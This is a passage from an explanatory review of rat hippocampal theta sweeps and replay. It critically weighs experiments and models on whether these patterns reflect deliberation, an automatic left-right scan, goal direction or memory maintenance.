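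The lesioned rats made more wrong choices than the intact rats both before and after finding the food, yet they looked back and forth about as often overall. Intact rats did this more before they had found the food than afterwards, while lesioned rats showed no significant change. This evidence for a difference between the groups is suggestive but weak, because Bett and colleagues tested each group separately, and a significant change in five intact rats and a non-significant one in six lesioned rats don't establish that the groups differ. Lesions had no effect on looking back and forth when the same rats chose between coloured curtains. So rats can look back and forth without much of a hippocampus, though the hippocampus may help determine when they do so in spatial tasks.

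### Johnson and Redish's recordings

Adam Johnson and David Redish connected this behaviour to sweeps in 2007. They recorded from region CA3 of the hippocampus in three rats on two mazes, and Johnson's thesis gives the details. The first maze had four T-junctions in a row. The correct sequence of turns changed only from one day to the next, and after a wrong turn at the last junction the rat had to travel more than three metres before it could try again. The second maze had a single junction. As the rat approached it, a low tone meant food on the left and a high tone meant food on the right, and the order of the tones was unpredictable.

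When a rat ran towards the last junction, the decoded position stayed close to its real one. When it paused there, cells with fields in the arms began to fire, and the decoded position moved out along one arm and then along the other. Johnson and Redish found that most of the decoded probability was in front of the rat rather than behind it. The activity was almost always in one arm or the other, whereas models of phase precession at the time predicted that it would spread into both at once.

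| Session | Cells | Laps | Correct | Sweeps per lap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four junctions, rat 1 | 62 | 36 | 92% | 1.10 |
| Four junctions, rat 2 | 70 | 85 | 78% | 0.36 |
| Tone maze, rat 2 | 72 | 49 | 63% | 1.10 |
| Tone maze, rat 3 | 33 | 61 | 93% | 0.21 |

Sweeps took up about 9 per cent of the time the rats spent at the choice point. They also occurred after mistakes. If a rat turned into an arm and didn't hear the click or tone that confirmed a correct choice, the decoded position moved ahead to the feeder or back towards the other arm, sometimes before the rat had turned round.

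Practice changed the sweeps on one maze but not the other. On the maze with four junctions, where the correct route stayed the same all day, the sweeps at first went down both arms. Sweeps into the unrewarded arm then became less common, and later the rats paused less and the cells represented distant places less. On the tone maze, where the correct side changed from lap to lap, the rats kept pausing and the sweeps kept going down both sides. This is the most persuasive part of the experiment, since deliberation should fade when a habit can replace it and persist otherwise.

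The evidence comes from four sessions and roughly 140 sweeps, a total calculated from the table. The tiny p-values come from treating each eighth of a second as a separate observation, so they don't show how much rats differ from one another. The table also shows no consistent link between sweeping and success, since the more accurate rat swept more on one maze and less on the other. Nautilus' *In Brain Waves, Scientists See Neurons Juggle Possible Futures* notes that Johnson and Redish did not examine whether left and right came in random or regular order. Miles and colleagues describe the sweeps as ending in the direction the rat finally took, but Johnson's results include no statistical test of that.

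### The argument from sweeps to deliberation

According to the deliberative reading, sweeps are probably the rat's brain simulating each option before deciding. During a sweep at a choice point, place cells represent places where the rat is not, and they fire in an order that follows a path the rat could take. Over several sweeps they cover the available options, and they do this when the choice is difficult. A brain that simulated its options before deciding would produce activity like this.

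This is an inference to the best explanation. Its conclusion could be false even if all its premises are true, because some other process might produce the same activity. The premises also vary in strength.

Sweeps almost certainly represent other places in an orderly way, and newer evidence suggests that this order requires coordination between cells. *Skipping ahead* (Robinson and Brandon, 2021) reviews experiments in which weakening the theta rhythm abolished sweeps but left the phase precession of single cells intact. *Multiple time-scales of decision-making in the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (Tang, Shin and Jadhav, 2021) also supports this. When Tang and colleagues moved each spike at random to another phase at which the same cell normally fired at that position, the resulting sequences were less orderly than the real ones.

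But sweeps also occur away from choice points, even on tracks that offer no choice of route. Anoopum Gupta and colleagues reported in 2012 that sweeps reach farther ahead of a rat when it speeds up and begin farther behind it when it slows down. In 2020 Wang, Foster and Pfeiffer found both forward and reverse sequences within single theta cycles, and suggested that the reverse ones might help the animal evaluate or store what it had just done.

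The best evidence that sweeps cover the options comes from Kay and colleagues, who studied twelve rats in a maze with a central arm and two side arms. A rat leaving the central arm earned a reward by entering the side arm it had not visited last. Some stretches of four sweeps alternating between the side arms will occur by chance, since four coin tosses alternate perfectly one time in eight. To account for this, the researchers shuffled the order of the theta cycles 10,000 times, and only 0.34 per cent of the shuffles contained as much alternation as the real data. Of the 141 alternating stretches they found, 93 were also unlikely when tested individually. The chosen and unchosen arms both appeared in the second half of the theta cycle, so timing within the cycle did not distinguish them.

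However, covering both options in a two-arm maze is weak evidence of deliberation, because any process that sends sweeps down whatever paths lie ahead will do so. The cells also represented some things that were not obviously options. Kay and colleagues found that the represented heading could flip between the way the rat was facing and the opposite way, twice in each theta cycle, even while the rat was running. It seems unlikely that a rat running towards a reward reconsiders several times a second whether to turn back. Overall, these flips were more common than in shuffled data, but the evidence for individual stretches of data is weak. Of 12,147 stretches, 767 passed a 5 per cent test, when about 600 would pass by chance. Comrie and colleagues take the findings to mean that the hippocampus represents possibilities in general, which is a broader idea than comparing courses of action.

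The weakest premise is that sweeps occur when the choice is difficult. It has some support beyond Johnson and Redish. Miles and colleagues cite recordings by Papale and others in which place cells were more likely to represent the unchosen option when rats looked back and forth than when they went straight through. *Mental exploration of future choices during immobility theta oscillations* reports that theta sequences in motionless animals favoured distant places, in particular the next choice in a memory task. But the alternation that Kay and colleagues found was common in rats that were running fast and not moving their heads from side to side. If that alternation is deliberation, then rats can deliberate without visibly hesitating, and researchers can no longer rely on hesitation to infer what sweeps are for.

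Kay and colleagues found that cells skipped theta cycles more often when a rat was approaching the fork than when it was coming back from it. In CA3 the median skipping index was 0.05 on the way out and −0.16 on the way back. They read this as an effect of the coming choice. The geometry could explain it too, because a rat heading for the fork has two arms ahead and a rat leaving it has one path. Comparing a free choice with a lap on which the rat already knew it had to go left, with both arms still open, would help separate the two explanations. Similarly, sweeps might scan from side to side automatically, whether or not the rat is making a choice.

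### Do sweeps predict the choice?

The sweeps that Kay and colleagues recorded did not reliably indicate the rat's decision, although one might expect them to if rats use sweeps to decide. This is a serious gap in the case for deliberation, because the most detailed record of alternating sweeps has no demonstrated connection to what the animals did.

The usual reply is that considering an option is different from choosing it. Someone weighing two job offers has to think about both, and an observer who knew only which offer they were thinking about at a given moment would learn little about which they would accept. Kay and colleagues compare the cycling to drawing samples from an internal store of knowledge, and the brain could then use those samples to decide. On this view, the hippocampus supplies the options, and other parts of the brain may compare them.

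This reply shows that deliberation could be taking place even though the sweeps don't predict the choice, but it doesn't supply evidence that it is. If sweeps count as deliberation whether or not they predict the choice, then prediction cannot test the idea. The sampling view needs other support, such as a brain signal that carries the result of the comparison, or a change in choices when researchers disrupt the sweeps.

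Some sweeps carry information about where a rat is going. In *Hippocampal theta sequences reflect current goals*, Wikenheiser and Redish (2015) found that sweeps reached farther ahead when rats set out for a distant goal than for a near one, and that this reach predicted the destination. When the rats arrived, the reach was similar wherever they had started. These results don't contradict Kay and colleagues, who examined which arm a sweep entered, not how far it went. But longer sweeps on the way to distant goals are at least as consistent with a rat that has already chosen as with one that is still comparing options.

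Tang and colleagues looked for the result of the comparison in the prefrontal cortex. They recorded there and in region CA1 of the hippocampus while nine rats learned the same kind of alternation task over eight sessions in one day. They recorded an average of about 44 place cells and 30 prefrontal cells per session. Prefrontal cells also fired in fast sequences within theta cycles, which nobody had established before. The hippocampal sequences represented the alternatives and the prefrontal ones predicted the coming choice, as the sampling view requires. The two kinds of sequence were coordinated in time.

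It is still only a correlation, and two other findings complicate it. The fast sequences in both regions remained intact when the rat chose the wrong arm, so a lack of sweeps does not explain the mistakes. Tang and colleagues also decoded activity over longer windows of 120 milliseconds, and in both regions it distinguished left trips from right trips while the rat was still on the central stem. The correct arm depends only on which arm the rat visited last, so a rat that remembers its last visit can choose the other arm before it gets near the fork. The prefrontal sequences might then reflect a decision already made without the hippocampal sweeps.

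## Are alternating sweeps a plan or an automatic scan?

*Left–right-alternating theta sweeps in entorhinal–hippocampal maps of space* (Vollan, Gardner and colleagues, 2025) reports that rats' sweeps alternate even when they are picking up crumbs on an open floor, with no maze arms to choose between. If sweeps alternated because a rat was weighing up two arms, they should have stopped alternating there.

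### Alternation in open space

Sixteen rats searched for scattered food in a box 1.5 metres square. Probes recorded 384 to 1,522 cells at a time in the entorhinal cortex, where grid cells are found, and the neighbouring parasubiculum. Every 10 milliseconds the researchers compared the activity of all the cells with their average activity at each point on the floor, and took the best match as the represented position. In the three rats with more than 1,000 recorded cells, they detected a sweep in 73 per cent of theta cycles. A typical sweep ran outwards in a straight line for about 22 centimetres, at about 24 degrees to one side of the rat's head direction, and the next sweep usually went to the other side.

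Sweeps alternated in 79.8 per cent of runs of three sweeps, compared with 61.1 per cent after the researchers shuffled the directions. The measure is lenient, since the shuffled figure is well above the 25 per cent that coin tosses would give, but every rat exceeded its own shuffled results by a wide margin. The alternation was clearest when a rat ran fast and straight, and it did not track the rat's steps or side-to-side head movements.

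A separate group of cells, mostly in the parasubiculum, represented a direction that flicked left and right in step with the sweeps. Vollan and colleagues call this the internal direction, because it differs from the direction the head is pointing. The timing of spikes between pairs of cells suggested that the direction cells steer the grid cells. Six of the rats also had probes in the hippocampus, where sweeps went to the same side as the entorhinal ones in 70 per cent of cycles and came about 19 milliseconds later. The hippocampus may therefore inherit its sweeps from the entorhinal cortex.

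Some sweeps went to places that no rat could have been planning to visit. When rats ran along narrow elevated tracks, the sweeps ran off the sides into empty air. An ordinary decoder could not have detected this, since it has no firing-rate map for places the rat has never been. Vollan and colleagues instead used grid cells, whose regular firing patterns keep the same spacing relative to one another from one setting to the next. This let them use a session in the open box to decode positions around the track. A second method, which repeatedly adjusted the represented path until it best explained the spikes, gave the same result and also showed sweeps passing through the high walls of the box.

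The sweeps continued in darkness, in unfamiliar surroundings and in sleep. In nine rats, the internal direction alternated in 70 per cent of runs of three during REM sleep, against 50 per cent in shuffled data. In slow-wave sleep, which lacks a steady theta rhythm, it alternated in only 52 per cent. A rat in REM sleep could conceivably be planning, but it is hard to see why it would need to choose between left and right several times a second.

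An automatic scan could still be useful, because it might let a rat map its surroundings without walking over every part of them. Vollan and colleagues simulated an agent that sent out a beam at every step, always in the direction that overlapped least with its earlier beams. To choose a direction, the agent needs only a fading record of those beams and no information about what is in any direction. On a straight path it settled into alternating between about 33 degrees left and 33 degrees right. When they moved it along the rats' real paths and gave it the rats' earlier sweeps, its choice of direction alternated in step with the recorded signal in 69 per cent of cycles, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance.

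### How tired cells can produce alternation

The agent's rule could follow from an ordinary property of neurons, without the brain having to compute it. Many neurons fire less and less in response to a constant input, which is called firing-rate adaptation. *A systems model of alternating theta sweeps via firing rate adaptation* (Ji, Chu and colleagues, 2025) showed that adaptation and the theta rhythm are together enough to make a model of the circuit swing from side to side.

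The first part of their model is a ring of direction cells, ordered by the direction each cell prefers. The activity gathers into a single bump on the ring, and the position of the bump is the internal direction. Input about the rat's real head direction holds the bump in place, while adaptation dislodges it. Models of this kind commonly give each cell a fatigue variable V, which follows the cell's activity U after a delay and is subtracted from its input:

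τ dV/dt = −V + mU

Here m sets the strength of the fatigue and τ sets how slowly it builds up and fades. As the cells under the bump fatigue, the bump moves towards less fatigued cells on one side, say the left. The head-direction input then pulls it back. The cells on the left are now more fatigued than those on the right, so the next excursion goes right. The theta rhythm raises and lowers the activity of the whole ring, which produces one excursion per cycle.

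In a toy model, two groups of cells, left and right, each receive an input of 10 in every cycle. Each group's total is its input minus its fatigue, and the group with the higher total fires. Firing adds 4 to a group's fatigue, and existing fatigue halves from one cycle to the next. If the left group happens to fire first, the totals in the second cycle are 6 for left and 10 for right, so the right group fires. In the third cycle they are 8 and 6, so the left group fires again. In the fourth they are 5 and 8, so the right group fires. The alternation never stops, although the two inputs are always equal and neither group has any information about a goal.

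In the full model, the direction ring pushes a second bump of activity across a sheet of grid cells, which traces the sweep. When Ji and colleagues removed adaptation, both bumps tracked the rat's real direction and position. Weakening the theta input reduced the side-to-side swings, which fits earlier experiments in which direction cells stopped skipping cycles when the brain area that paces theta was inactivated. The model also predicted that cells that skip cycles should respond to a wider range of directions, because the bump reaches them as it swings. Ji and colleagues confirmed this in 183 direction cells from the thalamus, 30 of which skipped cycles. However, any mechanism that swings the bump from side to side would predict the same result, so it is better evidence that the bump swings than that adaptation causes the swinging.

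*Spontaneous alternation of place-cell sequences in the open field through spike frequency adaptation* (Widloski, Theurel and Foster, 2025) gives the same kind of explanation for place cells, whose sequences also alternate from one side of the animal to the other. In the earlier model from *Firing rate adaptation affords place cell theta sweeps, phase precession, and procession* (Chu, Ji and colleagues, 2024), sweeps arise because adaptation drives the bump away from the rat's position and sensory input draws it back.

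Besides fatigue, inhibition between the two hemispheres could explain the alternation. *A Bihemispheric Circuit Mechanism Underlies Alternating Theta Sweeps in Parahippocampal Networks*, a conference abstract from the institute where Vollan works, reports parasubicular cells in the left hemisphere that fire during rightward sweeps and cells in the right hemisphere that fire during leftward sweeps. It proposes that the two groups inhibit each other in turn, much as circuits in the spinal cord alternate the legs in walking. Suppressing the cells in one hemisphere biased the sweeps to one side, which a model based on fatigue alone would not obviously predict. Under either mechanism, the alternation would occur whether or not the rat had a decision to make.

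### How a scan can look like a choice between arms

A scan in open space goes in straight lines, but sweeps at a fork seem to run up the stem and turn into an arm. Nakano and colleagues showed in September 2026 how a straight scan can appear to turn this way.

They simulated a rat running at 30 centimetres a second through a T-maze with a stem one metre long. In the first half of each theta cycle, the simulated entorhinal cortex represented the rat's actual position. In the second half, the represented position moved away from the rat at 8 metres a second, alternating between 20 degrees left and 20 degrees right of its heading from one cycle to the next. Each theta cycle lasted 100 milliseconds, so each sweep covered 40 centimetres and ended about 38 centimetres ahead of the rat and 14 to one side. The sweeps did not depend on the shape of the maze.

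This signal drove a population of place cells with fields along the track. Each cell's firing rate depended only on the straight-line distance d between the centre of its field and the represented position:

r = r_max · exp( −d² / 2σ² )

The maximum rate r_max was 20 Hz and the field width σ was 15 centimetres. If the rat is 20 centimetres short of the junction and the sweep goes left, the sweep ends in empty space beyond the crossbar, about 18 centimetres from the left arm. A cell with its field at the nearest point of that arm fires at about 10 Hz, and a cell with its field at the mirror-image point in the right arm fires at about 2 Hz.

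Nakano and colleagues then applied a standard decoder. It could only return positions on the track, so it decoded the sweep into empty space as the track position that best fitted the spikes, in this case one in the left arm. Over several cycles, the decoded position went up the stem and into the left arm, then up the stem and into the right, and this alternation was significant in a shuffle test. Farther from the junction, the same zigzag scan decoded as forward sweeps along the stem. The alternation between arms also appeared when some place cells had fields outside the maze, and when the simulation included three sets of grid cells with different spacings.

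So a decoder that places sweeps only on the track can make an automatic scan look like a rat considering each arm. This makes alternation much weaker evidence for deliberation, including the alternation that Kay and colleagues found, because they also decoded sweeps only onto the track. It doesn't show that real sweeps arise this way, so Nakano and colleagues examined recordings published by Vollan and colleagues, in which a rat visited the side arms of an M-shaped maze in turn. The M-maze is a T-maze whose arms each bend round a corner before reaching the reward. The data included 287 cells in the hippocampus and 681 in the entorhinal cortex and parasubiculum, all from one animal.

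As the rat approached the fork, the hippocampal sweeps alternated between the arms. Over 44 outward trips, 21 hippocampal cells strongly skipped theta cycles. Nakano and colleagues grouped these cells by which ones fired in the same cycles. One group had fields at the top left of the maze, and the other had fields at the top right. The skipping entorhinal cells also fell into two groups, one preferring leftward directions and the other rightward. Each entorhinal group fired before the hippocampal group on its own side, one by about 39 milliseconds and the other by about 29.

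They then looked for alternation in places where the rat had less to decide. On the way back from a side arm, the correct move was always to turn into the central arm, but the sweeps still alternated between the central arm and the opposite side arm. This could still reflect deliberation, since the rat was free to take the wrong turning and might have considered it. Deliberation is much harder to defend as an explanation at the outer corners, where the track bends and offers only one way to go. There too, the hippocampal cells formed two groups that fired in alternate cycles, one representing the corner and the other the arm beyond it, with matching entorhinal cells firing first. The pattern held at most of the corners, although in one case the fields within each hippocampal group were not significantly more alike than fields in different groups.

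Kay and colleagues also saw cells alternate in a place similar to the corners, and concluded that the represented heading was flipping between outward and homeward. The corner results suggest another explanation. Nakano and colleagues attribute the alternation to whether the cells' fields lie to the left or right of the rat's heading.

The real sweeps might still have followed the track instead of cutting across empty space. To test this, Nakano and colleagues simulated a second signal that stayed on the maze and turned into each arm alternately. Under this model, cells with fields in the arms should fire most when the rat reaches the fork. If the sweeps go straight, those cells should fire most a little earlier, because at the fork the sweeps overshoot the arms. The real cells fired most before the fork, as expected if the sweeps go straight. But the test used only 21 cells and was one-sided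 (t = 1.95), and a two-sided test would not have been significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

The lag and the forced-turn result come from only one rat, so both need repeating in other animals. The lag is, however, consistent with the 19 milliseconds that Vollan and colleagues found in six rats. Nakano and colleagues acknowledge that the lag doesn't show whether the entorhinal cortex drives the hippocampal sweeps or both follow a third area. Even so, the forced turns are the best evidence in the dispute about forks, because the sweeps still alternate when the rat has no choice to make.

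### Sweeps that point at remembered goals

A fixed scan cannot explain everything that sweeps do. In most mazes, a rat faces its goal and runs towards it, so a sweep in that direction could be following the head, the body or the goal. Yu and colleagues used the Honeycomb maze, which separates these directions. It has 61 hexagonal platforms that can rise and sink independently. A rat stands on one raised platform for about ten seconds, often turning round and round. Two neighbouring platforms, chosen more or less at random, then rise, and the rat steps onto one. The rat repeats this, usually taking an indirect route, until it reaches an unmarked platform where it has learned to expect food.

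To compare the three directions, Yu and colleagues measured how tightly the sweeps clustered relative to each:

R = (1/N) √[ (Σ cos θᵢ)² + (Σ sin θᵢ)² ]

N is the number of sweeps and θᵢ is the angle between sweep i and the reference direction. R is 1 if every sweep makes the same angle with the reference, and 0 if the angles are spread evenly around the circle. In the five rats, sweeps clustered most tightly around the goal direction, less around the movement direction, and only weakly around the head direction. When a rat moved away from the goal, its sweeps pointed behind it. After the researchers moved the food and four of the rats learned the new location, the sweeps pointed more towards the new goal than the old one.

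The backward sweeps are also evidence about how sweeps form. Yu and colleagues found that phase precession weakly reversed while rats moved away from the goal. There would be no reason for this reversal if each cell precessed independently, so here the sweep seems to govern the timing of the cells.

Yu and colleagues then asked whether the sweeps mattered to the rats' choices. Using sweeps from the last five seconds before each pair of platforms rose, they compared 24,200 that preceded a correct choice (the platform nearer the goal) with 7,938 that preceded an incorrect one. Rats made more mistakes far from the goal, so they corrected for distance. After this correction, sweeps pointed more consistently at the goal before correct choices than before incorrect ones. The difference was significant in one-sided tests across the five rats (p = 0.03 and p = 0.01 for two versions of the correction).

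This is more than Kay and colleagues could show, but it is only modest evidence of planning. During the wait, the rat did not know which two platforms would rise, so it cannot have been using the sweeps to compare them. The sweeps did not correlate with the direction in which the rat moved or faced next, which is evidence that they were not simply preparation for a movement. They also became more goal-directed over a session, even though the rats' choices did not improve. A rat that has stayed oriented may produce well-aimed sweeps and also choose well, without the sweeps contributing to the choice.

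Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-directed hippocampal theta sweeps during memory-guided navigation*, found both alternating and goal-directed sweeps in the same animals. Their rats either foraged at random for water or learned the locations of three water sources, which changed from session to session. During random foraging, the sweeps alternated left and right. Mesa reports that this alternation continued when the rats were heading for remembered sources, but with sweeps towards the goals mixed in. These goal-directed sweeps developed with learning, coincided with activity in the prefrontal cortex, and predicted the path the rat was about to take.

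Different test environments probably explain why the last finding differs from that of Yu and colleagues, who found that sweeps did not predict the next movement. In open space, a rat that knows where the water is can run straight to it, so a sweep towards the goal also follows the coming path. On the Honeycomb maze, the direct route is usually closed. If sweeps pointed at the goal in both experiments, we would therefore expect them to be linked to the coming path in open space, whether or not the rat had simulated the journey.

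### Sweeps that follow moving food

In August 2026, Vollan, Schellenberger and colleagues reported in *Adaptive modulation of theta sweeps in the brain's navigation circuit* that sweeps can follow a moving target without any earlier learning of where it will be. In the experiment, described in Norwegian SciTech News' *The Brain's Searchlight* (2026), a rat chased food that the researchers had tied to a fishing rod and pulled unpredictably around the floor. The sweeps narrowed from a wide left-right scan to a beam aimed at the food. When the rat lost the food and found it again, the sweeps turned towards it before the head did.

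To check whether the sweeps only anticipated the body's next turn, the researchers looked at moments when the food swung round behind the rat, so that the head had to turn one way while the food kept moving the other way. The sweeps followed the food, in some cases while the rat was sitting still. Ordinary head-direction cells elsewhere in the brain kept representing where the head was pointing.

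In another test, without the moving lure, rats walked into a dead-end tunnel for a reward and had to back out because the tunnel was too narrow to turn round in. Just before a rat began to reverse, its internal direction signal flipped by 180 degrees to point towards the exit behind it. Nothing outside the rat was drawing the signal backwards, so the flip seems to have come from what the rat was about to do.

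Vollan and his colleagues describe all this as attention-like rather than as attention, because people who concentrate on one thing miss others, and the experiments did not show that the rats overlooked anything away from the beam. Edvard Moser, one of the researchers, went further in an interview and called it a form of attention.

The alternating sweeps and the aimed ones may well come from the same circuit. Yu and colleagues took the adaptation model of Ji and colleagues and added an input that pulls the direction cells towards the goal. The simulated sweeps pointed at the goal when this input was on and went back to alternating when it was off. Vollan's recordings fit this model, since the parasubicular signal that swings from side to side in foraging rats stays pointed at the food when they chase it. The alternation is therefore probably a default that other parts of the brain can override.

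### Why pointing at a goal is not planning

Yu and colleagues conclude that theta sweeps are a basis for planning as the animal goes along. Their data show that the hippocampus represents the direction of a goal, which is useful but much less than planning in the sense of simulating options and comparing them. Suppose the goal is due north, and the two platforms that rise lie 30 and 90 degrees away from north. A rat could step onto whichever platform has the larger value of

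cos( platform direction − goal direction )

The values are 0.87 and 0, so the rat takes the first platform. A rat following this rule will usually choose well, and will choose better when its sense of the goal's direction is accurate, which is the relationship Yu and colleagues found. But the rule only compares directions and never represents the situation that would follow either step.

To simulate a route, the brain would have to represent a series of places in the order in which the animal could reach them, including any detours. The sweeps on the Honeycomb maze instead headed straight for the goal across platforms that had sunk out of reach. Neil Burgess, one of the researchers, told Mesa that they went that way "even though the rat can never go there". Detours distinguish a simulated route from a goal vector, which points straight at the goal. If a wall stands between a rat and its food,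 the vector points into the wall, while a simulated route goes around the end of it.

Nakano and colleagues point out that the M-maze provides a natural version of this test. While a rat runs up the central arm, the reward it is heading for is behind it, at the far end of a side arm that doubles back. A sweep aimed at the reward would therefore go backwards. The recorded sweeps went forwards to the left and right, so they were not goal vectors of the kind seen on the Honeycomb maze. They could have been the first stretches of two simulated routes, but an automatic scan would produce sweeps in the same directions.

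Comparing options requires still more, including a second option. A single sweep towards a known goal contains no alternative, and neither does a beam that follows a piece of food. The left-right scan does represent two directions, but apparently without regard to whether either is worth taking. The closest thing to a counterexample is a set of recordings that Comrie and others reported in 2024, which Nakano and colleagues discuss. In a complex maze, theta activity represented remote places, and these representations changed as the rules and rewards changed within a session. A fixed scan of the rat's immediate surroundings would have trouble producing that. *Mental exploration of future choices during immobility theta oscillations* reports that theta sequences in motionless animals favoured the next choice, which is hard to explain with a simple scan for the same reason.

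### The F-maze

In an ordinary T-maze, one option is on the rat's left and the other is on its right, so sweeps that alternate between left and right could be either an automatic scan or a survey of the options. Nakano and colleagues propose to separate these explanations with an F-shaped maze, in which both arms are on the right. The layout would change, but the rat would still have to visit the two arms in turn, and the paths would connect in the same way.

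The experiment would measure whether sweeps alternate between the two arms, and whether rats perform as well as they do in a T-maze.

| Sweeps in the F-maze | Performance | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Alternate between the two right-hand arms | Either result | The task shapes the sweeps, so they are not just a fixed left-right scan |
| Do not alternate between the arms | Worse than in the T-maze | The scan is automatic, but rats make use of it when it happens to fall on their options |
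| Do not alternate between the arms | Similar to the T-maze | Rats don't need the sweeps for this choice |

In the last case, Nakano and colleagues suggest that rats may rely on splitter cells, which fire differently on the same stretch of track depending on the trip the rat is making. If the sweeps did alternate between the two right-hand arms, researchers would need to record from several regions at once to find out whether the entorhinal scan had changed or the hippocampus was no longer following it.

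The second outcome would be the hardest to interpret. Rats may confuse two arms on the same side more easily than arms on opposite sides, in which case they would do worse even if sweeps had never helped them. The first outcome would still be compatible with sweeps that just cover whatever paths lie ahead, so the F-maze too would need some forced laps with both arms open. If the sweeps covered both arms on free laps but only the required arm on forced ones, they would depend on the decision rather than the layout of the maze.

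## Does replay plan the next route or store past ones?

In open space, a typical theta sweep covers about 22 centimetres. Replay can trace a path up to 10 metres long, so it is the better candidate for planning a whole journey. But much of replay covers places the animal has already been, and it might serve mainly to preserve memories. Experiments on rats have produced good evidence for both views, and their results conflict on whether replay before a choice is related to that choice.

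### Two directions of replay

The dispute goes back to two discoveries recounted in the Simons Foundation's *Hippocampal Replay* (2021). Foster and Wilson reported reverse replay in 2006. In 2007, Kamran Diba and György Buzsáki found both forward and reverse replay on the same track, forward mostly before a run and reverse mostly after it. Reverse replay seemed suited to learning from the last run, and forward replay to planning the next one.

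Replaying a route in reverse would help learning because each place's stored value is updated from the value of the place after it. Suppose a rat runs through places A, B and C to a feeder worth 1. All the stored values start at 0, the learning rate is 1 and the discount is 0.9. After one run, C has a value of 1, but A and B are still at 0 because the places after them had no value when the rat passed through. A reverse replay would raise B to 0.9 and then A to 0.81. A forward replay would update A before B had a value, so A would stay at 0.

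Reverse replay also responds to reward. Neuroscience News' *Brain Uses Backward Instant Replay to Recall Important Travel Routes* describes an experiment in which Foster's group changed the reward at one end of a track. Reverse replay there rose and fell with the reward, while forward replay stayed the same. In *Spatial localization of hippocampal replay requires dopamine signaling*, Kleinman and Foster (2024) silenced a major group of cells that release dopamine, a chemical that many brain cells use to signal unexpected reward. Ripples still increased where the reward had grown, but in unfamiliar surroundings, both ripples and reverse replay also increased where the reward had not changed.

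Forward replay on a straight track is weak evidence of planning because the rat has only one way to go. A fork is a better test. *The content of hippocampal “replay”* describes work by Singer and others with rats that had learned to choose correctly more than 85 per cent of the time. Just before the choice, their forward replay represented the correct path more often than the incorrect one. In Takahashi (2015), *Episodic-like memory trace in awake replay of hippocampal place cell activity sequences*, rats switched between three tasks in one maze, and only replays at the decision point reliably predicted which type of trial would bring the reward.

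### Paths to a remembered goal

Pfeiffer and Foster (2013), in *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals*, gave rats many more possible routes. Their arena was two metres square and had 36 small wells in the floor, which the experimenters could silently fill with chocolate milk. Rats alternated between searching for milk in a random well and returning to a home well, which stayed the same within a day but changed from day to day. No random well repeated during the first 19 trials of a day, so every trip home in those trials began from a new place. Rats took shorter paths to the home well than to the random ones, which showed that they remembered where it was.

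Over two days, Pfeiffer and Foster recorded 103 to 250 cells at a time in four rats. They found 2,028 replays that moved smoothly across at least 40 centimetres of the arena, each lasting about a tenth of a second. When a rat was away from the home well, its replays ended there more often than anywhere else, and this bias moved with the well on the second day. Replays did not favour places where the rats had spent more time, so familiarity did not explain the bias. The random well that had just given a reward rarely appeared in later replays.

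To compare a replay with the rat's path, Pfeiffer and Foster drew rings around the rat, 2 centimetres apart, and noted where the replay and the path crossed each one. If a replay crossed a ring due north of the rat, and the rat later crossed it 10 degrees east of north, the difference was 10 degrees. The differences clustered around zero for the rat's next path but were widely spread for its previous path. The match with the next path held in the first 19 trials, when the rats could not have been replaying an earlier trip between the same two wells. The replays were also not just covering whatever was in front of the rats, since the rats did not tend to face the way they were about to go.

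This is the strongest single case for planning, but reward could also explain it. The home well was both the rat's next destination and the only place that reliably gave a reward, so a process that replayed routes to well-rewarded places would favour it without planning anything. That explanation works less well for trips elsewhere. Replays before those trips also matched the path the rat was about to take, with less representation of the home well.

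### When the old goal differs from the next one

*Hippocampal replay reflects specific past experiences rather than a plan* (Gillespie, Astudillo Maya and colleagues, 2021) used a task designed to separate past rewards from the next destination. The maze had eight arms around a central box. On each trial, a rat took a little food at a home port, held its nose in one of two central ports for 2 to 20 seconds, and then visited one arm. Only one arm gave food, until the rat had earned between 4 and 15 rewards there. The food then moved without any signal, and the rat had to search for it.

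The four trained rats had plenty of time for replay before each choice. If replay were random, each arm would account for an eighth of the replays. During searches, about a fifth were of the arm that had held the reward in the previous round. Two rats replayed the arm they were about to enter slightly more often than chance, but the other two did not. The rats replayed the arm they had visited on the last trial much less often than chance.

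Replay still favoured the old arm once the rats had found the new one and were returning to it reliably. The new arm became consistently prominent in replay only after the rats had been rewarded there at least five times. This is relevant to Pfeiffer and Foster's result, because their rats repeatedly collected milk at the home well.

Gillespie and colleagues then tested whether replay was related to choice on single trials. On average, the rats replayed the arm they were about to choose less than once per trial, so they often chose an arm without replaying it. Two rats replayed the upcoming arm about equally often before correct choices and mistakes, and the other two replayed it more before mistakes. Rats were neither more nor less likely to go to the old goal after replaying it, which counts against the idea that the replay was a warning. Restricting the analysis to outward sequences, or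 to the last replay before each choice, made no difference.

The rats lost their preference for an old goal within a few trials, but they kept replaying it extra often for at least two more rounds. Among arms that had not given a reward that day, those unvisited for more than five trials were replayed more often than those visited in the last one or two. Both biases would make sense if replay refreshes memories that are valuable or likely to fade.

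The experiment is good evidence against the view that replay supplies the options for every memory-based choice. However, the rats knew all eight arms well, so they only had to remember which one was rewarded, without working out how to get there.

Gillespie and colleagues also cite a 2019 experiment by Carey, Tanaka and van der Meer, which resembles the case of the thirsty rat. Four rats ran a T-maze with food on the left and water on the right, and were short of food in one session and of water in the next. They mostly went to whichever they lacked, but their replay shifted towards the other arm. The shift appeared even in the rest period before the day's first run, when 13 of 15 changes between hunger and thirst moved replay in the opposite direction to behaviour. The rats had favoured that other arm the day before, which could explain the shift, but the strength of that preference did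 not predict the replay bias. Replay also did not predict the choice on individual trials.

Evidence from mazes with electric shocks is mixed. Gillespie and colleagues mention a 2017 experiment in which rats replayed a place where they had been shocked and then avoided it. In *Enhanced Reactivation of Remapping Place Cells during Aversive Learning*, however, nearly all replays occurred at the reward site between trials and showed no bias towards the safe or the dangerous arm. One rat twice replayed the dangerous arm and then the safe one just before entering an arm. This looks like deliberation, but the rat had no choice of arm on those trials.

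### Replay around moved barriers

On the Honeycomb maze, sweeps went straight toward the goal, even across sunken platforms that the rat couldn't use. Replay is better at avoiding blocked routes. In *Flexible rerouting of hippocampal replay sequences around changing barriers*, Widloski and Foster (2022) used a smaller arena with nine wells and the same alternation between home and random wells. Before most sessions, they placed six transparent barriers in 12 possible slots (924 possible arrangements), and they moved the home well each time. Some rats completed more than 90 sessions.

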